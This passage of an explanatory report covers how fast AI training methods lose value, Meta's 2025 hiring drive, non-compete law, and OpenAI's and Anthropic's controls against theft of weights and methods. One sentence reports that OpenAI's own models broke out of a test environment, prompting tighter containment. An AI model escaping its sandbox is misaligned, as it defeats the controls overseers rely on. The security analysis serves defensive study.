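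The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with AI risk. It tracks the least computing power any model has used to reach a given benchmark score. It estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing result, including by distillation, falls 60-fold a year. This rate may be more relevant to a competitor who is catching up, but it depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels.

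Reasoning was an unusually large improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and a colleague that it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training. On some benchmarks, it was as important as the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But a reasoning model costs more to run because it writes so much before answering.

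### How far behind are the followers?

Estimates from 2026 of the lag between leading and following models range from roughly four to nine months, partly because they compare different groups of models. Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on, so its figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

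Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first closed model in each period of AI development. For reasoning, they counted 8.5 months from o1 to an updated version of R1 in May 2025, because the original R1 was still somewhat behind o1. In the next period, when companies competed to build models that carry out long tasks, open models took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They say that catching up takes half as long in each period as in the one before. But six months is closer to 70 percent of the reasoning figure, and three periods are not much evidence for a trend.

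The estimates can also go out of date quickly. In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot AI released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The lag may now be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would suggest that distillation had been helping Chinese labs catch up, although tighter chip supplies would also widen the gap.

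Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long competitors will take to reach the leader's present level, which is what anyone valuing a secret needs to estimate. That time may be longer or shorter than the past gap, depending on how much computing power competitors can get and whether anyone tells them what to try.

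### What would a twofold gain be worth?

Suppose a company plans a training run that would cost $500 million with publicly known methods, and a secret method reduces the computing power needed by a factor *g*. The saving in millions of dollars is:

500 × (1 − 1/*g*)

A twofold gain saves $250 million. A 1.25-fold gain saves $100 million, the amount Amodei mentioned for a secret of a few lines of code. His figure is therefore plausible for a modest improvement to one very large run. A tenfold gain saves $450 million, less than twice as much as a twofold gain, because no method can save more than the cost of the run.

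The gain also amounts to a lead in time. If methods across the field improve by a factor *r* each year, public methods will catch up with the secret one after ln *g* / ln *r* years. For a twofold gain and threefold yearly progress, this is ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. Someone who obtains the secret later saves less, because public methods have already closed part of the gap. After *t* months, a twofold gain saves 500 × (1 − *r*^(*t*/12) / 2) million dollars, and nothing once public methods have caught up.

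| Yearly improvement | Lead from a twofold gain | Saving at once | After 2 months | After 4 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 11.2 months | $250 million | $217 million | $180 million | $138 million |
| 3-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 7.6 months | $250 million | $200 million | $139 million | $67 million |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 6.0 months | $250 million | $185 million | $103 million | Nothing |
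| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 3.6 months | $250 million | $133 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 2.0 months | $250 million | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The choice of *r* therefore affects a secret's value about as much as its age does. Two experts could both cite published research and still give a court different values for the same four-month-old method, one saying $180 million and the other saying nothing.

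This calculation assumes that new public methods replace the secret one. If they can be combined with it instead, the secret keeps its full value until a competitor finds the same method, and then loses all of it at once. For a buyer who thinks rediscovery is equally likely at any time during the next year, the expected saving on a run that starts after six months is $125 million.

The reasoning models show how misleading an average rate of progress can be. With a tenfold gain and threefold yearly progress, the formula gives OpenAI a lead of about 25 months, but open models caught up in 8.5 months by Cloutier and colleagues' measure. o1 had shown competitors which approach to pursue, so they did not have to wait for ordinary progress to add up to a tenfold improvement.

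Training time further shortens a secret's useful life. Ho gives three months as a plausible length for a training run. If a method gives a lead of 7.6 months, a competitor that got it on the day of its discovery would have 4.6 months of that lead left when its model was ready.

Several other things could make the secret worth much more or less than $250 million:

- **Experiments.** AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, not on final training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research which found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of computing power to develop and test. A competitor that already knows the answer can skip much of that.
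- **Later runs.** The same method may save money on every model a company trains until something better replaces it.
- **Sales.** A company that releases a better model first may win customers worth far more than the computing power it saved.
- **Overlap.** The competitor may already have a technique that does part of the same job, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.
- **Running costs.** A method that makes training cheaper can make each answer more expensive.

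The $250 million is also only what whoever takes the secret would save, and, as in Ding's case, the owner's loss may be very different.

### Do methods matter as much as weights?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, argued in Situational Awareness (June 2024) that training secrets were at least as important to protect as weights, and arguably more important at the time, because a stolen model would soon be out of date, while a stolen method would improve every model the thief trained afterwards. Better methods have the same effect as more chips, and he estimated that American secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Leading companies had also stopped publishing their best work, so their advantage would grow unless it leaked. He thought they were already developing the most important methods for future systems, so it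 would be too late to start protecting those methods once the weights became dangerous.

Three months later o1 seemed to support him, since it used an unpublished method that Ho estimates was worth about a tenfold increase in computing power. Then DeepSeek published its own version, which supports the usual reply that ideas spread anyway. Cloutier and colleagues write that "Nothing stays secret forever" and that the only question is how long it takes. On this view, strict secrecy slows down a company's own researchers to gain a few months' lead, and the supply of chips matters more. Epoch AI supports the last point. Ho doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenth of a competitor's computing power, partly because the leaders can copy the followers' ideas too.

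A lead of a few months may still be worth protecting. If methods improve tenfold a year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having slightly more than twice the computing power. Ideas may also usually spread more slowly than they did with the reasoning models. Anyone who used o1 could see that it spent time thinking, and OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning was responsible. Using a model doesn't reveal methods that only made its training cheaper, or experiments that failed. Without an insider's help, competitors might take years to learn about these, or might never do so.

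Whether stolen weights or stolen methods are worth more also depends on who takes them. A thief without much computing power can do little with a training recipe. If the largest gains do grow with scale, a stolen method is worth most to large competitors and to governments with their own data centres.

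## Meta's 2025 recruitment drive: know-how that moves lawfully

A company that wants to know how its competitors build their models can hire the people who built them. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception. Within three months it had set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and was hiring researchers for it from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The press coverage of these hires is about pay rather than stolen files. The offers are the best public evidence of what people with this experience can earn, although the pay also covers much besides their knowledge.

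### How Meta built the team

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began by asking Alexandr Wang for advice. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the two spoke for about 44 minutes and that Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo two days later. Its first principle was that a few exceptional people matter more than a large staff. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49 percent stake, and Wang moved to Meta to lead the new group.

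At the end of June Zuckerberg named 11 recruits. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) lists seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the start-up Sesame. Zuckerberg's memo credited one of them, Trapit Bansal, with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of thought at OpenAI, the approach behind o1. In a message that Wired published, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told his staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". But the researchers were legally free to leave.

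### What Meta offered

The best-known figure for Meta's offers came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted (Quartz, *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). Bosworth implied that only a few people in very senior roles might have had such offers, and one of the new recruits denied getting a $100 million signing bonus (Bort and Temkin, 2025, *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*). According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Bosworth explained that the $100 million was total compensation. He and Altman therefore disagreed mainly about how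 Meta would pay the money and how many people had received such offers.

Journalists citing unnamed people later reported even larger sums. In *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, Siegler quotes Wired's report that Meta made at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff. Bloomberg, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal reported figures for individual researchers.

| Who received the offer | Reported amount | Reported by | Meta's response or the outcome |
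|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 OpenAI employees | Up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first | Wired | Meta denied the figures |
| Ruoming Pang, head of Apple's AI models team | More than $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | He joined, then left after about seven months |
| Matt Deitke, a start-up founder | $125 million, then up to $250 million over four years | The New York Times | He refused the first offer and accepted the second |
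| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | The Wall Street Journal | Meta called the description inaccurate. He refused, but joined later that year |

Zuckerberg said many of the published numbers were inaccurate, but acknowledged "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025). The totals are also maximums. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* reports that Pang's package depended on reaching certain milestones. The value of any pay in shares also rises and falls with Meta's stock price.

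Even a fraction of these sums would be far above normal pay. Research scientists at Meta earned a median of about $400,000 a year, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025). A package of $300 million over four years comes to $75 million a year, almost 190 times that median.

### Paying for a start-up's team and its technology

Large companies have also paid start-ups to license their technology while hiring the people who developed it. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay Character.AI, a chatbot company, a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence and about 30 employees, including Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left Google in 2021. That is about $90 million a person, roughly what Meta's most expensive recruits could earn in a year or two. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion for a licence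 from Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion had just collapsed.

The licence makes the transfer of secrets lawful. Someone who leaves a company has to keep its confidential settings and test results to themselves, but if the start-up has licensed them to the new employer, its former employees can use them openly there. The difference in price between hiring people with a licence and without one reflects more than the value of the secrets. The fee also pays the start-up's investors, who might otherwise object to losing the team, and the arrangement may attract less attention from competition authorities than a takeover would.

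Meta's investment in Scale AI was a different kind of deal, since Scale kept operating as a supplier. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, see the investment as essentially a way to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. It also gave Meta a large stake in a company that could learn the plans of Meta's competitors from their orders. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using Scale, so part of what Meta had paid for lost value as soon as the deal became public.

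### Who stayed, and what Meta gained

Some recruits left almost at once. Gizmodo reports that Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the superintelligence group in its first two months, including long-serving Meta employees who went to OpenAI. Meta said the departures were normal. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Shengjia Zhao, one of the developers of ChatGPT, threatened to go back to OpenAI and signed the paperwork before Meta named him chief scientist. It adds that, according to Meta, Zhao had been a leader of the group from the start.

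Pang left for OpenAI in February 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. OpenAI had pursued him for months, although he had told colleagues he was happy at Meta. In August Jiahui Yu, one of the original 11, resigned to start a company, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Tulloch left in September, after waiting for Meta to launch its new AI assistant, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

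Wang was still Meta's AI chief in late November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*), and Meta has kept hiring. According to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026), it recruited Metz in August, after he had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026. Know-how therefore moves both into and out of Meta. Metz knows how two of its competitors work, while Pang, who ran the superintelligence group's AI infrastructure, took his knowledge of it to OpenAI.

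The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models released around the same time with published weights. Kan and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of rebuilding a team from nothing, and thought the next version, released in July, was much closer to the leaders. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, the group's first model that Meta calls "frontier-class".

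It therefore took Meta nine months to release a model that still trailed cheaper competitors, and about 15 months to release one that it considered among the best. If a few researchers from OpenAI could have just told Meta how to build such a model, Meta should have caught up sooner. The recruits may still have saved it a lot of time, since nobody knows how long the old team would have needed. Meta was also buying far more computing power and had assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the recruits.

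### What was Meta paying for?

Deitke's offer suggests that Meta was willing to pay as much for talent alone as for talent with know-how from a leading laboratory. He had made his name at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation that publishes its models and data, and had then helped found a start-up. He had few secrets from leading laboratories to bring, yet his reported package was about as large as those Meta offered OpenAI's researchers. Pang's case is similar, since Apple's models were not among the best and Meta hired him for infrastructure.

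But Meta chose most of its first recruits from OpenAI, which suggests that experience of leading models mattered too. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told The Washington Post (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer) that top researchers need mathematics, software engineering and practice on systems of thousands of chips. Few organisations own such systems, so few people have had that practice. What they gain from it is mostly skill, which they can take to any job, but they gain it while learning their employer's secrets.

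Meta's spending on computers explains why such skill is worth so much to the company. Meta expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. A researcher paid $75 million a year would need to make that equipment less than 0.06 percent more productive to cover their pay. The threshold is higher in practice because some of the equipment runs advertising and recommendations, but it's still low. The economist Avi Goldfarb made a similar argument from Meta's 2024 profit of $62.4 billion. Someone who could raise that profit by 10 percent would be underpaid at $100 million, he said, though nobody knows whether any researcher can.

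Meta was also paying for speed, because training new researchers to this level would have taken years. Its finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Famous recruits attract others too. Amy Anton, a recruiter for a venture capital firm, compared them to a star quarterback, but warned that "a trophy case of researchers" does not make a team and that existing staff may feel undervalued.

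Meta may also have benefited by weakening a competitor, although there is no public evidence that it intended to. OpenAI responded by granting more shares, letting employees own them sooner and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. An offer can therefore cost a competitor money even if the employee turns it down. Evidence of lasting damage is harder to find. In June 2026, Kahn's *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* reported doubts about whether the laboratory could stay at the forefront after Shazeer and others left, but by late October the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a new Google model first.

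Meta's pay packages reflect what it was willing to pay for skill, reputation, speed and know-how together, so they don't show what trade secrets alone are worth. A court using them to value a secret would first have to subtract the value of everything the employee was free to sell.

### What a recruit may bring, including failures

A recruit can lawfully use general skill, anything published and a trained sense of which ideas are promising. Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. The commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says that the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work can be a trade secret. Taken literally, the commentary could require an engineer to repeat a former employer's mistakes. During *Waymo v. Uber*, Judge Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to get "a frontal lobotomy" before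 starting the next job.

Suppose a recruit from OpenAI hears a new colleague at Meta propose an expensive experiment that OpenAI has already tried without success. If the recruit says "I wouldn't spend our budget on that", that is probably just professional judgment. Describing the size of OpenAI's run, the settings and the point at which it failed would probably disclose a secret. The recruit could also say nothing and choose another project. Any of these responses would save Meta the experiment.

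OpenAI would have little chance of detecting any of them, since Meta could have many innocent reasons for having no record of the experiment. The recruit may not even be able to distinguish the failure at OpenAI from similar ones in published papers. Hiring several people from the same team makes this worse, because each may remember a different part of a method, and together they could reconstruct it without anyone knowingly revealing much.

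### Ways to slow people down

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, and since 2024 this has also applied to agreements signed in other states. The law makes an exception for people who sell their business, so a founder who sells a start-up can promise not to compete with the buyer. Companies also cannot simply agree not to recruit one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements in the 2000s, and later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their engineers.

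British law is more favourable to employers. Courts can enforce a non-compete agreement that protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using such agreements to keep some UK staff from joining competitors for six months, or a year for some senior researchers, while continuing to pay them. Google said it used them selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, said staff wrote to him "in despair" every week asking how to escape the agreements, which he called an abuse of power.

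These delays are long compared with the time a training secret stays valuable. In the earlier example of a $500 million training run, with methods improving threefold a year, a secret worth $250 million to a competitor who gets it immediately is worth $67 million after six months and nothing after a year. Six months' leave for someone who earns $400,000 a year costs $200,000. If Google would lose as much as a competitor gained, the leave would pay for itself even if only one departing researcher in 900 knew such a secret. Much of the remaining burden falls on the employees, because their own knowledge also goes out of date and a start-up may not be able to wait for them.

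American companies rely more on shares. An employee typically earns the right to a grant of shares gradually over about four years, which is called vesting, and an employee who leaves loses any shares that haven't vested. Someone who resigns one year into an evenly vesting four-year grant of $40 million gives up $30 million. A competitor can cover that loss, and Meta's offers included compensation for forfeited shares. Vesting therefore makes recruiting more expensive but doesn't protect a secret from a competitor with enough money.

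Competition for staff can also lead companies to speed up vesting, which makes a job more attractive but leaves employees with less to lose when they resign. Retention bonuses work only until employees can leave and keep the money.

### Does free movement help innovation?

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston by letting engineers carry ideas from one firm to the next. The two regions differed in many other ways, so later researchers looked for places where the law had changed.

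Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to follow inventors before and after the repeal. Movement between employers fell by about 8 percent compared with states that still refused to enforce the agreements, and it fell more among specialists. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, examined legal changes across many states and found that a typical increase in enforcement reduced patents by 16 to 19 percent over the following decade. Patents are an imperfect measure for AI companies, which keep many of their methods secret.

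Jessica Jeffers, in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, found that when states enforced non-competes more strictly, fewer skilled employees left and existing companies invested more in equipment, but fewer new companies started. This trade-off could matter in AI, where a company may spend millions of dollars on an experiment whose result fits in one sentence. If a researcher takes that result to a competitor, the competitor gets part of the benefit without paying for the experiment.

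So far, though, free movement has not kept AI companies from investing. Meta nearly doubled its capital spending while competitors were hiring its researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew under California's rules. A ban on joining competitors would not have protected Meta from anyone in 2025, when it was in a weaker position, and would have kept it from hiring the people it needed to improve.

The security argument for restrictions is stronger, and the studies of patents and investment do not address it. Each time a researcher changes jobs, another company has to protect the same knowledge, which is only as safe as the least careful company keeps it. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, so a method that a competitor guarded closely could have spread worldwide through a recruit's new project. A short paid leave for the few people who know recent and valuable methods would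 reduce this risk and do much less harm than a general non-compete. It would not help with secrets that stay dangerous for years, because the researcher would still know them when the leave ended.

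## OpenAI and Anthropic: controls on what staff can see and copy

A company that can't keep its researchers from leaving can still limit how many of them learn a secret and how easily they can copy it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly described some of these controls. Anthropic has published more detail, mostly about model weights. Press reports from 2025 say that OpenAI guards ideas by keeping them inside small project groups.

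### OpenAI's project tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its internal security. The central change was a policy called "information tenting", which allows only the staff admitted to a project to see and discuss the work. OpenAI had restricted the development of o1 to designated team members in this way, according to Gülen's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the policy separated even senior staff from one another.

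Tents reduce the number of people who could leak a method. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.5 percent chance of passing it on in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* people in the tent, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.995^*n*

If each person independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 20 people, 63 percent with 200, and over 99 percent with 1,000. Nobody has measured the real chance per person, but for any small figure the risk rises with the number of people who have access. A tent also leaves investigators with fewer people to question and helps the company show a court that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Ding's lawyers could argue that Google had not taken such measures, because more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents.

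OpenAI began the changes months before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and sped them up afterward. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but tents can't stop a competitor from distilling a model or finding a method independently. The details of o1's training seem to have stayed inside OpenAI until the model launched, yet DeepSeek published a similar method four months later.

The other reported measures restrict copying and physical access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes fingerprint scanners at the entrances to some office areas. Fingerprints are harder to lend than badges; an intern at Google scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China. OpenAI also keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, so nobody can upload files from them to a personal account. Elsewhere, it blocks connections to outside networks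 unless someone has approved them, so an upload to an unapproved site fails, whereas ordinary monitoring would only record it.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI also vets its staff more thoroughly. The company hired Dane Stuckey, previously head of security at the data company Palantir, to run the expanded programme and appointed the retired general Paul Nakasone to its board.

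### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, confirms some of these measures in general terms. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, requires more than one person to approve access to them and keeps detailed logs. It screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors its systems for unusual activity. It runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with most outbound connections blocked.

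The framework names weights, training data and customer data as examples of critical assets. It doesn't mention the tents or explain how OpenAI protects training methods. OpenAI has separately said that it runs an insider-risk programme, without describing what the programme does.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave more detail. The company said it was reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay on even when no one is using them. It was also removing shared services that an attacker could use to move between systems, and improving its security logs. These changes limit what a dishonest employee could reach, but OpenAI made them mainly because its own models had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also focuses on containing and monitoring models.

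### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. Under the second level, ASL-2, it defended its weights against opportunistic theft. It activated the third, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed stronger protections. The main concern was that someone with stolen weights could run the model without safeguards and get help making biological or chemical weapons.

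Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. These rules prevent an employee acting alone, or a hacker who has taken over one employee's account, from reaching the weights.

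Anthropic said its limits on the speed of outgoing data were preliminary and that it expected to lower them over time, until stealing a whole model without detection would be very difficult. It allows only approved programs to run on company computers and requires extra review of some changes to the code that handles weights and security. It also plants decoys that no employee has a legitimate reason to open, so any access to one is a strong warning sign.

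At that time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or closely related tasks. The company had expected to need 5 to 10 percent.

Many researchers can do their jobs without a copy of the weights. They can send questions to a model through an internal tool and study its answers while the file stays on a guarded server. In October 2024, Anthropic set out plans for research tools that work this way, along with several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role (Anthropic, 2026). The plans covered "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run) as well as weights. They also included regular sweeps of offices for listening devices. Two years later, prosecutors alleged that an OpenAI engineer had hidden such a device in a conference room.

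Anthropic described the plans as non-binding. The standard it activated seven months later focuses on weights, and Anthropic says only that its wider security programme also covers other intellectual property. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far it has compartmentalised its training methods.

### The insiders left out of the standard

The written standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers it should stop, but a footnote removes many of them. It divides insiders into two groups:

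- **Basic insiders** have no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process weights.
- **Sophisticated insiders** have permanent access or can request temporary access.

The standard covers only basic insiders. Whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" depends on their access, regardless of skill or criminal intent. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour's access is therefore sophisticated, but a salesperson without such access is not, even if they are an expert hacker.

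Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working under a government's influence. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

Critics in the AI safety community disagreed. One estimated that hundreds of people with both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights now fell outside the standard. Some of them worked for cloud companies, not Anthropic. These companies run Claude on their own machines, so some of their staff need access to the systems that process it, and some of the companies build competing models. On a literal reading, an executive at a rival could count as a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic would not be promising to protect the weights from that person.

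Anthropic still supervises the people covered by the exclusion. Two-person approval applies to employees who need the weights, and Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have their own protections against insiders. But the company declined to promise that the controls would work against someone with legitimate access who was determined to misuse it. That is a reasonable admission, but calling the change minor was misleading. Levandowski and Ding both had legitimate access to the files they took, and a standard for those files with the same exclusion would not have covered either man.

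### Anthropic's rules now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It said that it had hoped to coordinate with governments on safeguards that are "difficult for one company to achieve alone", but that only parts of its original plan had worked out. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends stronger protection against insiders across the industry. Once AI can replace a leading company's researchers or dramatically speed up their work, even malicious employees with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO", should not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic can't promise to follow the industry recommendations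 by itself.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, notes that ASL-3's scope still excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as governments that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. It lists ten controls on weights, including hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts and the rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved locations. The public version withholds caveats about six of the ten, and readers can't tell which six.

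Some of the controls have become stricter since 2025. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, much as OpenAI's systems reportedly did a year earlier.

### What each control can stop

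The two companies' lists now look similar. The controls on them work against different leaks, and most do more for weights than for ideas.

| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access | Staff outside a project learning or repeating its methods | Project members who change jobs |
| Approval by two people | One person, or a hacker with one account, reaching the weights | Misuse by someone with a good reason for access |
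| Limits on data volume | Bulk copying of weights | Small files and anything people remember |
| Blocked outbound connections | Uploads from company systems to personal accounts | Conversations |
| Logs and alerts | Long periods of unnoticed copying | The first copy, if the alert comes afterwards |
| Background checks | Hiring someone with hidden ties or a record of theft | People whose plans change after they join |
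| Keeping weights apart from research code | Researchers holding weights they don't need | The code and the methods in it |

Background checks before hiring would have done little to prevent the thefts that reached court. Levandowski had worked at Google for eight years before he downloaded its files, and Ding had worked there for almost three. Nothing in the public record suggests that either had planned a theft when Google hired him. A company can repeat the checks later and regularly ask staff about outside jobs and investments, but employees can lie, as Ding did.

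Two-person approval works best when the second person understands the request and can notice if it makes no sense. A busy colleague may approve anything plausible, but even a careless approval leaves a second name in the log, which makes it harder to take weights quietly.

Logs always produce evidence, but someone has to review it. Google's system tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day. If software wrongly flagged one harmless transfer in 10,000, it would raise about 600 false alarms daily. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 100 hours, a full day's work for more than 12 people. Alerts work better on a small set of systems where almost any transfer is unusual, which is easier to arrange for model weights than for the documents researchers use every day.

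### Why data limits don't protect a recipe

To make the theft of a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, take at least 30 days, a company would have to limit outgoing data to about 0.6 megabytes per second. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its actual limits.

| What leaves | Approximate size | Time at 0.6 megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's weights | 1.56 terabytes | 30 days |
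| The files Levandowski downloaded | 9.7 gigabytes | 4.5 hours |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 3 seconds |
| A one-page training recipe | 3 kilobytes | 0.005 seconds |
| A method someone remembers | Nothing to transfer | No time |

At this speed the security team would have a month to notice someone stealing the weights, but it could not interrupt the transfer of the recipe. To make one page take 30 days, the company would have to slow the connection to about one character every 14 minutes, which is too slow for anyone to work.

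A limit on data volume therefore becomes more useful as models grow. At the same limit, a model twice as large takes twice as long to steal, but the recipe for training it may still fit on a page. The limit also covers only the systems that hold the weights. Researchers discuss recipes in meetings and write about them in messages and planning documents, which they need to open on ordinary laptops.

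Blocking connections altogether works better for code, because it stops even small files from leaving. But a researcher who has spent months improving a recipe will remember its main points. The only technical control that helps then is the tent, which limits how many people have that knowledge. Beyond that, the labs have to rely on confidentiality agreements, paid leave and giving staff good reasons to stay.

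### RAND's security levels

In its 2024 study of stolen weights, RAND ranked security by the strongest attackers a company could probably stop.

| RAND level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber forces |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those forces |

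ASL-3 doesn't match any of these levels exactly. Anthropic says it designed ASL-3 to stop organised criminals, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by governments, which would put it around SL3. But SL3 also includes protection against insiders, and Anthropic says ASL-3 doesn't cover those who can access the weights, the group that matters most for leaks by staff.

Anthropic's current policy suggests that the industry will probably need security close to SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation, not a description of its own security. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which attackers its controls should stop, so outsiders can't confidently place those controls on RAND's scale.

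The required level of security may also keep rising. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its models to become more attractive to thieves as it makes distillation harder and checks customers more strictly, because stealing the weights becomes cheaper by comparison as a way to get the same abilities. Anthropic also rents computers from a growing number of suppliers, some with better security than others.

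RAND designed its security levels to protect weights, so a high level is only weak evidence that a company's ideas are safe. A company could keep its weights on a network that no government could break into, and an employee could still reveal its best training method at a conference dinner. RAND's 2026 study of leaked methods starts to address ideas, but limits on a network would not affect most of the leak routes it added.

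### How long companies take to notice

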